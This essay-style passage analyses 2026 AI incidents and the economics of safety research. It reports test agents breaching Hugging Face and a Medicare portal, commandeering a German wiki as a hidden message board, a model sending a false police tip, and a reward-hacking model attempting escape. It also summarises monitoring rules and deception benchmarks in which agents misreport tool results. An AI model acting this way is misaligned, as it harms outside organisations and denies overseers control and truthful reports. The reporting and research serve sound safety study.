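Both companies did more than patch the particular flaws. OpenAI now requires AI monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. If the monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the work. OpenAI is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. (That would also make an agent easier to trust with a firm's invoices, so the response to a warning can itself help sales.)

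In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It had already tightened its hacking tests after earlier incidents. In July it disclosed that three of its models had compromised real organisations' systems, and in August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The tests and most of the training were running again by the end of August.

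Development slowed most clearly at OpenAI, which stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, more than five weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its most advanced research.

If OpenAI set the pace for the whole field, a complete two-week stop would delay powerful AI by about two weeks. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had sped things up by one to four weeks, a range that includes this delay, while Habryka's estimate was much higher, at 8 to 16 weeks. The true delay from those two weeks was probably smaller because OpenAI kept doing other research and its rivals kept working, though the run on hold could have added to the delay. Judging by OpenAI's and METR's autumn figures, the pauses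 didn't noticeably interrupt the longer trend.

Restrictions on products were rarer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued during the pause. The best example of a restriction came on September 28, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had caused trouble in the summer, so OpenAI seems to have learned something general from those incidents. But by November it was selling the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

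### What governments and customers did

Australia's response went furthest. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the months of silence. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer flew to Sydney to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the company admitted its first responses "fell short". The government plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. Information Age says the breach strengthened the government's case for such a law, which suggests that it was already considering one.

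Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to keep its documents. These investigations could lead to penalties, but they don't restrict what a developer may build.

| | Fault patched | Product restricted | Law changed | Development slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Not at the time; GPT-6.1 Astra held back later, for a similar fault | Investigations by US states | Yes, for weeks |
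| Medicare portal | Yes | No | Planned for 2027 | No separate pause announced |
| Anthropic's website actions | Retraining under way | Only internal tests | Calls for regulation | At most slightly, through the limits on testing |

The US government had restricted a product more drastically in June, when an order it issued in response to Amazon's tests led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. None of these incidents was public yet, so a government can act on a test result without waiting for a real failure, at least when the danger is hacking and the government has the power to act at once. This counts against the claim that people always ignore demonstrations that cause no harm.

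Buyers of AI agents showed little sign of caution. Within weeks of admitting that its own models had hacked real systems during testing, Meta launched its Muse agent, and millions of people set it up. OpenAI launched Dots in September, the month Australia learned of the breach, and later widened access. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when most of these events happened, but other causes, such as a strong rival model, explain the slowdown better than the incidents do. The large American banks that restricted outside agents in October were cautious, but mostly because of concerns about identity and control.

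Customers may have had good reason not to react. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without the protections that OpenAI gives its products. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A firm using ChatGPT therefore learned little from the attack about the product it was paying for. The false police tip should worry the firm with the invoices more, because it came from a model that was already on sale and did something its instructions didn't forbid.

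The same result supports the concern that patches hide problems. The product's protections suppressed the behaviour but left the tendency in the model, so a customer could have used the product for months without seeing anything wrong.

Hugging Face, the victim, also didn't ask for less AI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said safety required "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When OpenAI apologised to Australia, it also offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences. If attacks by AI mainly make people want more AI for protection, warnings will slow development less than their supporters hope.

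A pollster would have to ask an identically worded question before July and after October to find out whether the public became more worried, because sales don't measure worry. Even a large rise in worry could have had other causes.

### Rival explanations

The main alternative explanation is that AI's growing abilities alarmed people, and would have done so without any accident. OpenAI said in early August that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of how well the model could hack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that no single event had decided the wider slowdown. 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* reports that Altman attributed the slowdown to a series of research findings, as abilities grew faster than expected and several measurements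 showed some degree of misalignment. He had a motive to play down the accident, but the early Astra announcement fits his account.

Anthropic also took precautions that no public failure had prompted. In April, months before it knew of any break-in, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers and that its defenses had not kept up with its own use of agents. That month it also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about four weeks because it was producing flawed tasks faster than it could check them. These measures were about as disruptive as anything it did after July.

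Departures from AI companies also drew attention. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge of public attention to the risk. Coxon resigned after the Hugging Face incident but before the Medicare breach and the police tip became public, so timing alone doesn't show how much of the attention was due to his resignation and how much to the incidents.

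The individual responses are easier to explain than the general mood. Alabama's subpoena and Australia's inquiry concerned particular breaches and probably would not have happened without them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for curbs on AI within two days of OpenAI's admission, well before Coxon resigned. The delay to Astra was probably due more to capability than to failures, and both presumably contributed to the two-week training pause.

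The two explanations partly overlap. The agents got into Hugging Face because they were skilled and persistent, and a weaker model would have failed at the first obstacle. People were frightened because an AI system had competently done something nobody asked for. Research that stops models from inventing figures and misreading digits therefore doesn't prevent this kind of warning.

### Whether safety work produces warnings

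The public would probably never have heard of most of these incidents without the developers' own records. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the false tip until the company found it in its test logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching billions of old training and test runs, a search it began because of Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 hacking tests and found three compromised organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger search.

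One discovered failure thus exposed several others. It also means that a count of published incidents is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened before it started searching, so the autumn's run of disclosures reflects the searching more than any change in the agents. Roughly,

public warnings = failures × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose agents cause 100 incidents a year, and their developer detects 10% of them and discloses half of those. The public hears of five. If safety work halves the number of incidents but raises detection to 60%, the public hears of 15, so better safety has tripled the number of warnings. But if the developer also starts disclosing only a tenth of what it detects, the public hears of three.

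Real-time monitoring can have the opposite effect. OpenAI says its existing monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its chief scientist admitted that it hadn't applied them to these tests because it had underestimated the model. With the monitors running, there might have been no breach, no subpoena and perhaps no training pause. The warning would have stayed inside the company, where earlier warnings had achieved little. In late May, a team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, and OpenAI stopped only after another company had been harmed.

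That is the strongest evidence in these events that small private failures aren't enough. But OpenAI could have publicised a near miss, so it isn't a reason to leave the monitors off. Researchers can also produce some evidence deliberately. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as severe. Nobody was hurt, because another AI model simulated all the systems it attacked.

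Whether the public hears of such failures still depends largely on the developer. OpenAI officials knew for weeks that their agents had taken over a German wiki to use as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters had published the story. OpenAI then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, monitoring puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic searched its logs and had to apologise for a false murder tip. A developer that never looked would have had nothing to report, and a buyer might well have thought it safer than Anthropic.

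## Telling work that reduces risk apart from work that adds usefulness

Anthropic reduced a risk when it searched its logs for misbehaving agents, and the search probably didn't attract customers. Most safety research has more mixed effects. In his January 2023 exchange with Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks tried to separate the safety and capability components of truthfulness.

He divided it into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and counted only the last two as safety goals. He considered accuracy, or having correct beliefs about the world, a capability goal, because a model that was as good as possible at finding the truth would be a general research tool, which companies would probably use to build stronger AI.

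Training on blurry scans would make the invoice agent more accurate, so it would misread fewer digits. Better calibration would make it report low confidence in a smudged figure. Greater honesty would make it admit that it had never opened an attachment.

The firm would presumably pay for all three improvements, which is why Christiano thought that even honesty research had commercial effects. Hendrycks answered that he used "general capabilities" to mean skills that help with almost any task, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions, rather than whatever makes a product more valuable. He also wanted to use measurements to decide what counts as safety work. He counted making image classifiers resist attacks as safety work because it tends to make them worse at recognising ordinary images. He said that if it ever became the best way to improve ordinary recognition,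 many capability researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else.

Hendrycks was talking about general ability and Christiano about market value, so both can be right about honesty. Getting better at graduate physics increases a model's ability without making it worth more to the firm. If the model starts reporting when it has not opened an attachment, the firm might pay much more for it, even though it has learned no new skill.

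### Measuring the overlap with general ability

General ability is the easier of the two to measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, tested whether the models that do best on safety tests are simply the most capable ones.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then looked for the weighted total of the 12 results that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capability score is

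w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. A large Mixtral model scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, then calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

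| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Handling questions chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration, by calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
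| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The two calibration rows use accuracy on a general knowledge test for the comparison instead of the capability score. In every row, a higher score means a safer model, so negative figures mean more capable models did worse.

Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. These tests make it easy to present a gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce that it had made AI more truthful, even though the gain would mostly be in what Hendrycks calls accuracy.

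The two measures of calibration disagree because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence, the average squared error, on which the Brier score is based, is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always assigns its answers 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time but always assigns 85% confidence is less well calibrated, yet its Brier score is only about 0.06, where lower is better. The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but it is misleading for judging which of two models is better calibrated.

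### Newer tests and honesty

The 2024 correlations are dated, since they come from models several generations old, and they were also imprecise. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation of at least 39%, positive or negative, about one time in 20 by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the figures above 75%, but the true correlations for calibration error and jailbreaks may be close to zero.

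Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that such results can be unstable. Among seven models, those that refused or failed more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −64%, but among 18 models the correlation was 2%. In another comparison, more knowledgeable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding these actions weakened from −44% to −16% when the researchers increased the number of models from 21 to 40.

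A larger study partly confirms the original finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that some safety tests still track capability. In one question from a well-known bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and models' accuracy on this test tracked their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests. The researchers also found that tests that share a format tend to produce similar results. TruthfulQA and several of the capability tests are multiple choice, so the format may explain part of their 81.2% correlation.

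Researchers have also built tests that separate lying from error. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave each model a task that a false statement would help it complete, such as writing a persuasive press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way to establish what it believed. They counted the model's first statement as a lie if it contradicted this belief, whether or not the belief was correct. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

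The scoring may exaggerate the second figure. A model could be scored as lying about a question only if it had a consistent belief about it, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a belief. If the small one has beliefs on 60% of the questions and the large one on 90%, their rates of lying are 30% and 45%, so the large one looks less honest. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a summary of the same research, reports that other versions of the honesty score gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations. According to Scale Labs, the people who wrote the prompts also tried to catch out particular models from 2024, which may have made those models look worse than others. The results are good evidence that scale doesn't make models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them dishonest.

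Honesty can improve even when accuracy doesn't, though. The researchers raised the honesty scores of two Llama models by about 12 and 9 points by adding an instruction to be honest and truthful, which can't have taught the models any facts.

Newer models still deceive. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 1,532 work tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that gave the agent a reason to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a reviewer who wouldn't check. The tasks gave the agents the relevant facts, so an agent that claimed to have downloaded a file after a tool had reported that the file didn't exist was misrepresenting something it had been told.

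Every model deceived more often when it had a reason to, but capability didn't predict which model would be worse. In tasks that involved reporting what a tool had done, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 36% of the second versions and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 in 67%. In coding tasks, the rates were 64% for Opus 5 and 28% for Haiku 4.5. Another Claude model judged the cases, but it agreed with human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

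*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar split, with leading models hallucinating less while researchers document cases of strategic dishonesty. This supports Hendrycks's division fairly well. Larger models become more accurate but apparently not more honest, so honesty research can add more than accuracy research to what companies would achieve just by building larger models.

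### Why a low correlation doesn't mean low commercial value

A low correlation is evidence that scaling alone doesn't deliver a property. Customers may still be willing to pay for that property, in which case the research that provides it may be worth a great deal. For example, the firm with the invoices is waiting for models that resist prompt injection, but without safeguards, Mythos 5 was easier to hijack than the less capable Sonnet 5.

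*Safetywashing* comes close to this point but doesn't develop it. One argument it calls dubious is that self-driving cars aren't widespread because they aren't robust enough, so making them more robust would improve their general capabilities. The premise is about what companies can sell, while the conclusion is about what the system can do. The paper's correlations can refute the conclusion, but they don't test the premise.

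The correlations also compare different models, whereas a researcher wants to know what her own project will do. Developers that spend more on computing may also spend more on safety training, and then safety scores would rise with capability even though scale didn't cause the improvement. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who had made them, which suggests that developers' choices matter a lot.

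A more direct test is to apply a technique to one model and measure its safety and general ability before and after. *Safetywashing* warns that researchers tend to stop controlling for general ability. Early studies of how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures adjusted for ordinary accuracy, but later work drifted towards measures that improve automatically as classifiers get better. This is a good reason to prefer tests with the control built in. But even a perfect test of this kind would not measure the commercial effect.

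### Two questions to ask of a project

It seems better to ask separately which harms a piece of safety work reduces and which uses it enables. To answer the second question, a researcher has to identify someone who is holding back from releasing or using AI, such as a developer withholding a model or a firm keeping a clerk instead of using AI, and explain why the work would change that decision.

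The table applies both questions to six kinds of work. "Evidence" means measurements or documented cases support the entry, and "judgement" means the entry is an inference.

| Work | Harms it reduces | Uses it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing hallucination | False figures and advice that people act on (evidence) | Data entry and customer service without review (judgement) |
| Calibration | Errors that people miss because the model sounded sure (judgement) | Jobs in which an agent handles clear cases and passes on doubtful ones (judgement) |
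| Resisting prompt injection | Theft and leaks through hijacked agents (evidence, from tests) | Access to email, accounts and payments (weak evidence) |
| Misuse safeguards | Help with hacking (evidence, from tests) and with biological weapons (judgement) | Public release of a model that its developer is withholding (evidence) |
| Fewer needless refusals | Few, mainly people going without harmless help (judgement) | Ordinary work that safeguards block, such as biology questions (evidence) |
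| Detecting deliberate deception | Concealed failures now, and loss of control over stronger systems later (judgement) | Long unsupervised projects, including AI research (judgement) |

All six kinds of work make some use of AI possible, so a researcher can't avoid commercial effects just by choosing a safety topic. The evidence for this is strongest for misuse safeguards, because Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public but restricts the same model without them. The evidence is weaker for work on prompt injection, because millions of people gave Meta's agent access to their accounts even though its models did comparatively badly in tests. The main difficulty with making this claim about work on hallucination is that businesses have adopted AI quickly even though some leading models still guess rather than decline to answer.

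Reducing needless refusals does the most for usefulness relative to safety, because a model that refuses a request is no more useful to the customer than one that can't fulfill it. But Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer that just makes a model more willing to answer will probably get more dangerous answers too. A classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more precisely avoids this. It may also help safety indirectly, because developers are under less pressure to weaken a safeguard that seldom annoys customers.

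Some safety tests can't detect this problem because they reward caution alone. In one test that Wang and colleagues examined, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. Someone who fears that powerful AI could hide its aims has more reason to want this work than any other in the table, but a dependable lie detector would also make agents more useful. *Truthful AI* suggests that trustworthy systems could broker deals between people and help to prevent fraud. Developers might also use a lie detector to decide which of their own research agents to leave unsupervised, and this could speed up AI development more than sales to outside customers would. Hendrycks acknowledged in 2022 that lie detection could uncover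 knowledge hidden inside a model and so enable more advanced uses. He suggested that researchers could reduce this effect by studying how a model represents truth instead of searching for hidden knowledge.

The two questions don't produce a single score, because people could agree on what belongs in each cell and still weigh it differently. Someone who expects catastrophe from faster AI progress will give a large negative weight to the uses that the work makes possible, while the British government would count many of them as benefits.

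### Whether commercial aims steer safety research

If funding goes to useful work, we would expect companies to favour safety work that lets their customers use AI for more things. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five leading AI companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research.

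Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias came mainly from universities. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with a set of high-risk topics in deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. Those percentages include papers that weren't about safety, so they don't show what share of safety papers covered these topics. The researchers identified the topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed papers that used other words.

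Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but they didn't test either explanation. The shortage of papers on hallucination seems at first to count against the commercial explanation, since fewer hallucinations should make AI easier to sell.

The breakdown by topic is more informative. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, the researchers attributed 24 papers on hallucinations and other factual or coding errors to companies and 28 to universities. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so errors took up about 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. Medicine and misinformation each took up 0.5–0.6% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities'. Companies thus paid more attention than universities to the fault that customers notice most, and less to misinformation,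 which mostly harms other people. We would expect this pattern if commercial interests steered the companies' research, but the numbers are small and companies' staff may simply have different skills.

Published papers may also give a poor picture of what companies work on. A company has reason to keep secret any method that makes its product more dependable than a rival's, and to avoid publishing evidence of harm that could be used in a lawsuit. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons. Companies could therefore be doing a lot of work on hallucination that doesn't appear in these counts.

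*Safetywashing* argues that work gets called safety research because a safety team did it, a company wants to look responsible, or a researcher hopes to win a grant. If so, some of the money that funders set aside for safety pays for capability research that companies would have done anyway.

Work that reduces risk but makes AI less useful would be the clearest test of whether commercial interests steer research. In 2022, Hendrycks described one candidate, which he called power-averseness: a model avoids gaining more power than it needs for its task. He expected this to restrict what models can do and make them less valuable, especially in war, and asked what military would want it. Only a handful of people were working on it at the time. A funder who wants to reduce risk without helping sales could start by funding this work, though developers would have little reason to use the results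 unless a law required it.

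## When a safer system causes more total harm

Total harm can rise if people respond to safer AI by using much more of it, because total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the average harm per use. If better training halves the average harm an agent does per invoice, total harm rises only if firms give it more than twice as many invoices.

### How much extra use cancels the gain

Reliability work usually reduces only part of the harm an AI system causes. Suppose each use causes 1 unit of harm on average, with 0.9 from ordinary errors, such as invented figures, and 0.1 from misuse or deliberate misbehaviour. Halving the errors leaves 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 units per use. Total harm then rises if use grows by more than about 82%, since 1/0.55 is about 1.82.

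If ordinary errors cause a share s of the harm and researchers remove a share c of those errors, total harm rises once use exceeds 1/(1 − cs) times its old level.

| Share of harm from ordinary errors | Growth in use that cancels halving the errors | Growth in use that cancels removing 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 426% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thinks ordinary errors cause most of the harm can therefore welcome much more use, but even slight growth in use should worry someone who thinks most of the harm comes from misuse or hidden aims.

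Only growth in use caused by the reliability work counts. If use was going to double from 100 to 200 and the work raises it to 230 instead, total harm is about 127 units, compared with 200 without the work.

The formula also assumes that new uses are no more dangerous than old ones. Suppose the firm's agent gets four invoices in 100 wrong and the clerk catches 90% of the mistakes, so 0.4 wrong payments go out per 100 invoices. If the developer halves the error rate and the firm stops checking, two wrong payments go out per 100 invoices. That is five times as many as before, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes and handles the same number of invoices.

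### Adding the risk from reaching powerful AI sooner

Under the acceleration argument, total expected harm also includes the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. A tiny change in that chance can outweigh all the other effects. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, raising its probability by one in a million adds 8,000 expected deaths. Reliability work that prevented 500 deaths a year from ordinary errors would take 16 years to prevent that many.

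The same arithmetic applies in reverse if the work lowers the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million. Nobody can measure so small a change, so the answer depends mainly on the number people know least about.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents one way to estimate how development time affects risk. In its model, three developers race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from another group's worked example and treats it as the top of a range. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. Taking one month longer than full speed lowers H by about 0.083 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

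At that rate, a week changes the chance by about half a percentage point, or 5,000 in a million. The earlier estimates were that safety researchers' contribution to revenue might speed up AI by about one to 12 weeks, so the effect on risk could be large. But the month in Gan's model falls in the most dangerous period, while safety research continues. A week lost years earlier would probably matter less.

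Delay helps in this model only because developers learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would mean living with dangerous systems for longer, and the total risk would rise. So whether moving faster is more dangerous depends partly on how productive safety research is, including the research that critics say speeds AI up.

### Subtracting the benefits

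The overall outcome can improve even when total harm rises, because people also benefit from using AI. Suppose each use brings 10 units of benefit. At first, 100 uses bring 1,000 units of benefit and 100 of harm. After researchers halve ordinary errors, use doubles, bringing 2,000 units of benefit and 110 of harm. Total harm has risen by 10%, but net benefit has more than doubled, from 900 to 1,890.

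A firm's choice to use more AI is evidence that the firm gains from it. Other people may still lose, because many of AI's potential harms affect third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Suppose a new use is worth 0.3 units to a firm and does 0.55 units of harm, of which the firm bears only 0.05. The firm will go ahead because it gains 0.25 units, even though the total harm exceeds the benefit.

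### The safety-performance tradeoff

These sums take the growth in use as given. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and Emery-Xu, instead models how developers would choose to respond to a safety gain. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for studying competition in AI, announced a web app for the model on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site.

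In the model, each developer chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. Higher performance brings a larger reward if there is no disaster. A safety breakthrough lifts the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But the breakthrough also lets a developer build a more powerful system without taking more risk, and its competitors may do so if it doesn't. Developers therefore trade part of the safety gain for performance, and Modeling Cooperation says competition can lead them to trade away all of it.

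Developers can't respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance if they are at the "performance boundary", where further gains are prohibitively expensive. Careless developers are probably there already, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Developers who hold back out of caution can still increase performance, and a small safety improvement may make them more reckless. Safety research is therefore more certain to help when developers are careless than when they are fairly careful.

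*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a little evidence about which kind of developer to expect. Participants often chose the faster, unsafe option, even in the version where the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. If companies behave this way, they are already so incautious that they couldn't become much less careful. But risk-taking in a game may be a poor guide to how managers behave when their company's survival is at stake.

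In the model, total risk ends up higher than before the breakthrough only if two further conditions hold. The improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical formula must determine who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

The increase can happen more easily in a companion model from a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In this model, two rival states can each deploy a powerful version of a technology, a weaker but safer one, or nothing. To see why risk can rise, suppose a developer facing a similar choice can release a basic system worth 60 with a 5% chance of disaster, or a powerful one worth 100 with a 45% chance, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. The basic system has an expected value of 57 and the powerful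 one 55, so the developer chooses the basic one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 35%. Its expected value rises to 65, the developer switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 35%. The switch would have lowered the chance of disaster only if researchers had cut the powerful system's risk to below 5%.

In one of the draft's numerical examples, the leading state holds back if deploying its most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, while below about 17% both states always deploy theirs. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Past a certain point, further improvements always help. The more hostile the states are to each other, the sooner they reach that point, because bitter rivals deploy even when the risk is high. The sudden changes in behavior arise partly because each state has only a few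 versions to choose from, whereas a real developer can usually make smaller adjustments.

In Gan's model, developers respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels only part of the safety gain. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers raise the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

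The model also covers rules that require more safety work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, if a rule made all developers spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 54%. A common speed limit would cut it to about 6%, but the period would last 69 months instead of 18.

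Neither Gan's model nor the safety-performance tradeoff model captures the main claim of the acceleration argument. In Gan's model, developers don't earn money from customers that they could spend on more computing. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its tradeoff model ignores the possibility that safety gains encourage researchers to develop new technologies, which would push out the performance boundary. It expects some of the safety gain to be lost in that case, though probably less than when developers start far from the boundary. The model doesn't calculate this loss, so it can't rule out a rise in total risk by this route.

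### How drivers responded to safer cars

Risk compensation means using something more, or less carefully, because it has become safer. The best-known evidence comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required safety features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that these rules had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). He found that fewer people died inside cars, but that more deaths among others, such as pedestrians, cancelled the gain. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he called the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking somewhat more risk.

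Later researchers mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman had. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of compensation. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, came closer to Peltzman. They estimated that drivers' responses weakened the effect of the rules considerably, although the estimates were imprecise.

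These studies mostly used totals for whole countries, which can't show who bought the safer cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom switched to a car with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to choose airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this to mean that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they had no data on speed, and their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

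*Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, says Peltzman's results have been proven wrong. That seems right about full compensation among ordinary drivers but too strong about partial compensation, which several of the later studies support.

### Why AI companies may not behave like drivers

Racing drivers may be a better comparison than commuters, because a little extra speed can decide who wins a race. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, so that on average the safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same. AI developers also compete to be first, which suggests that their extra risk-taking would cancel more of a safety gain than commuters' does.

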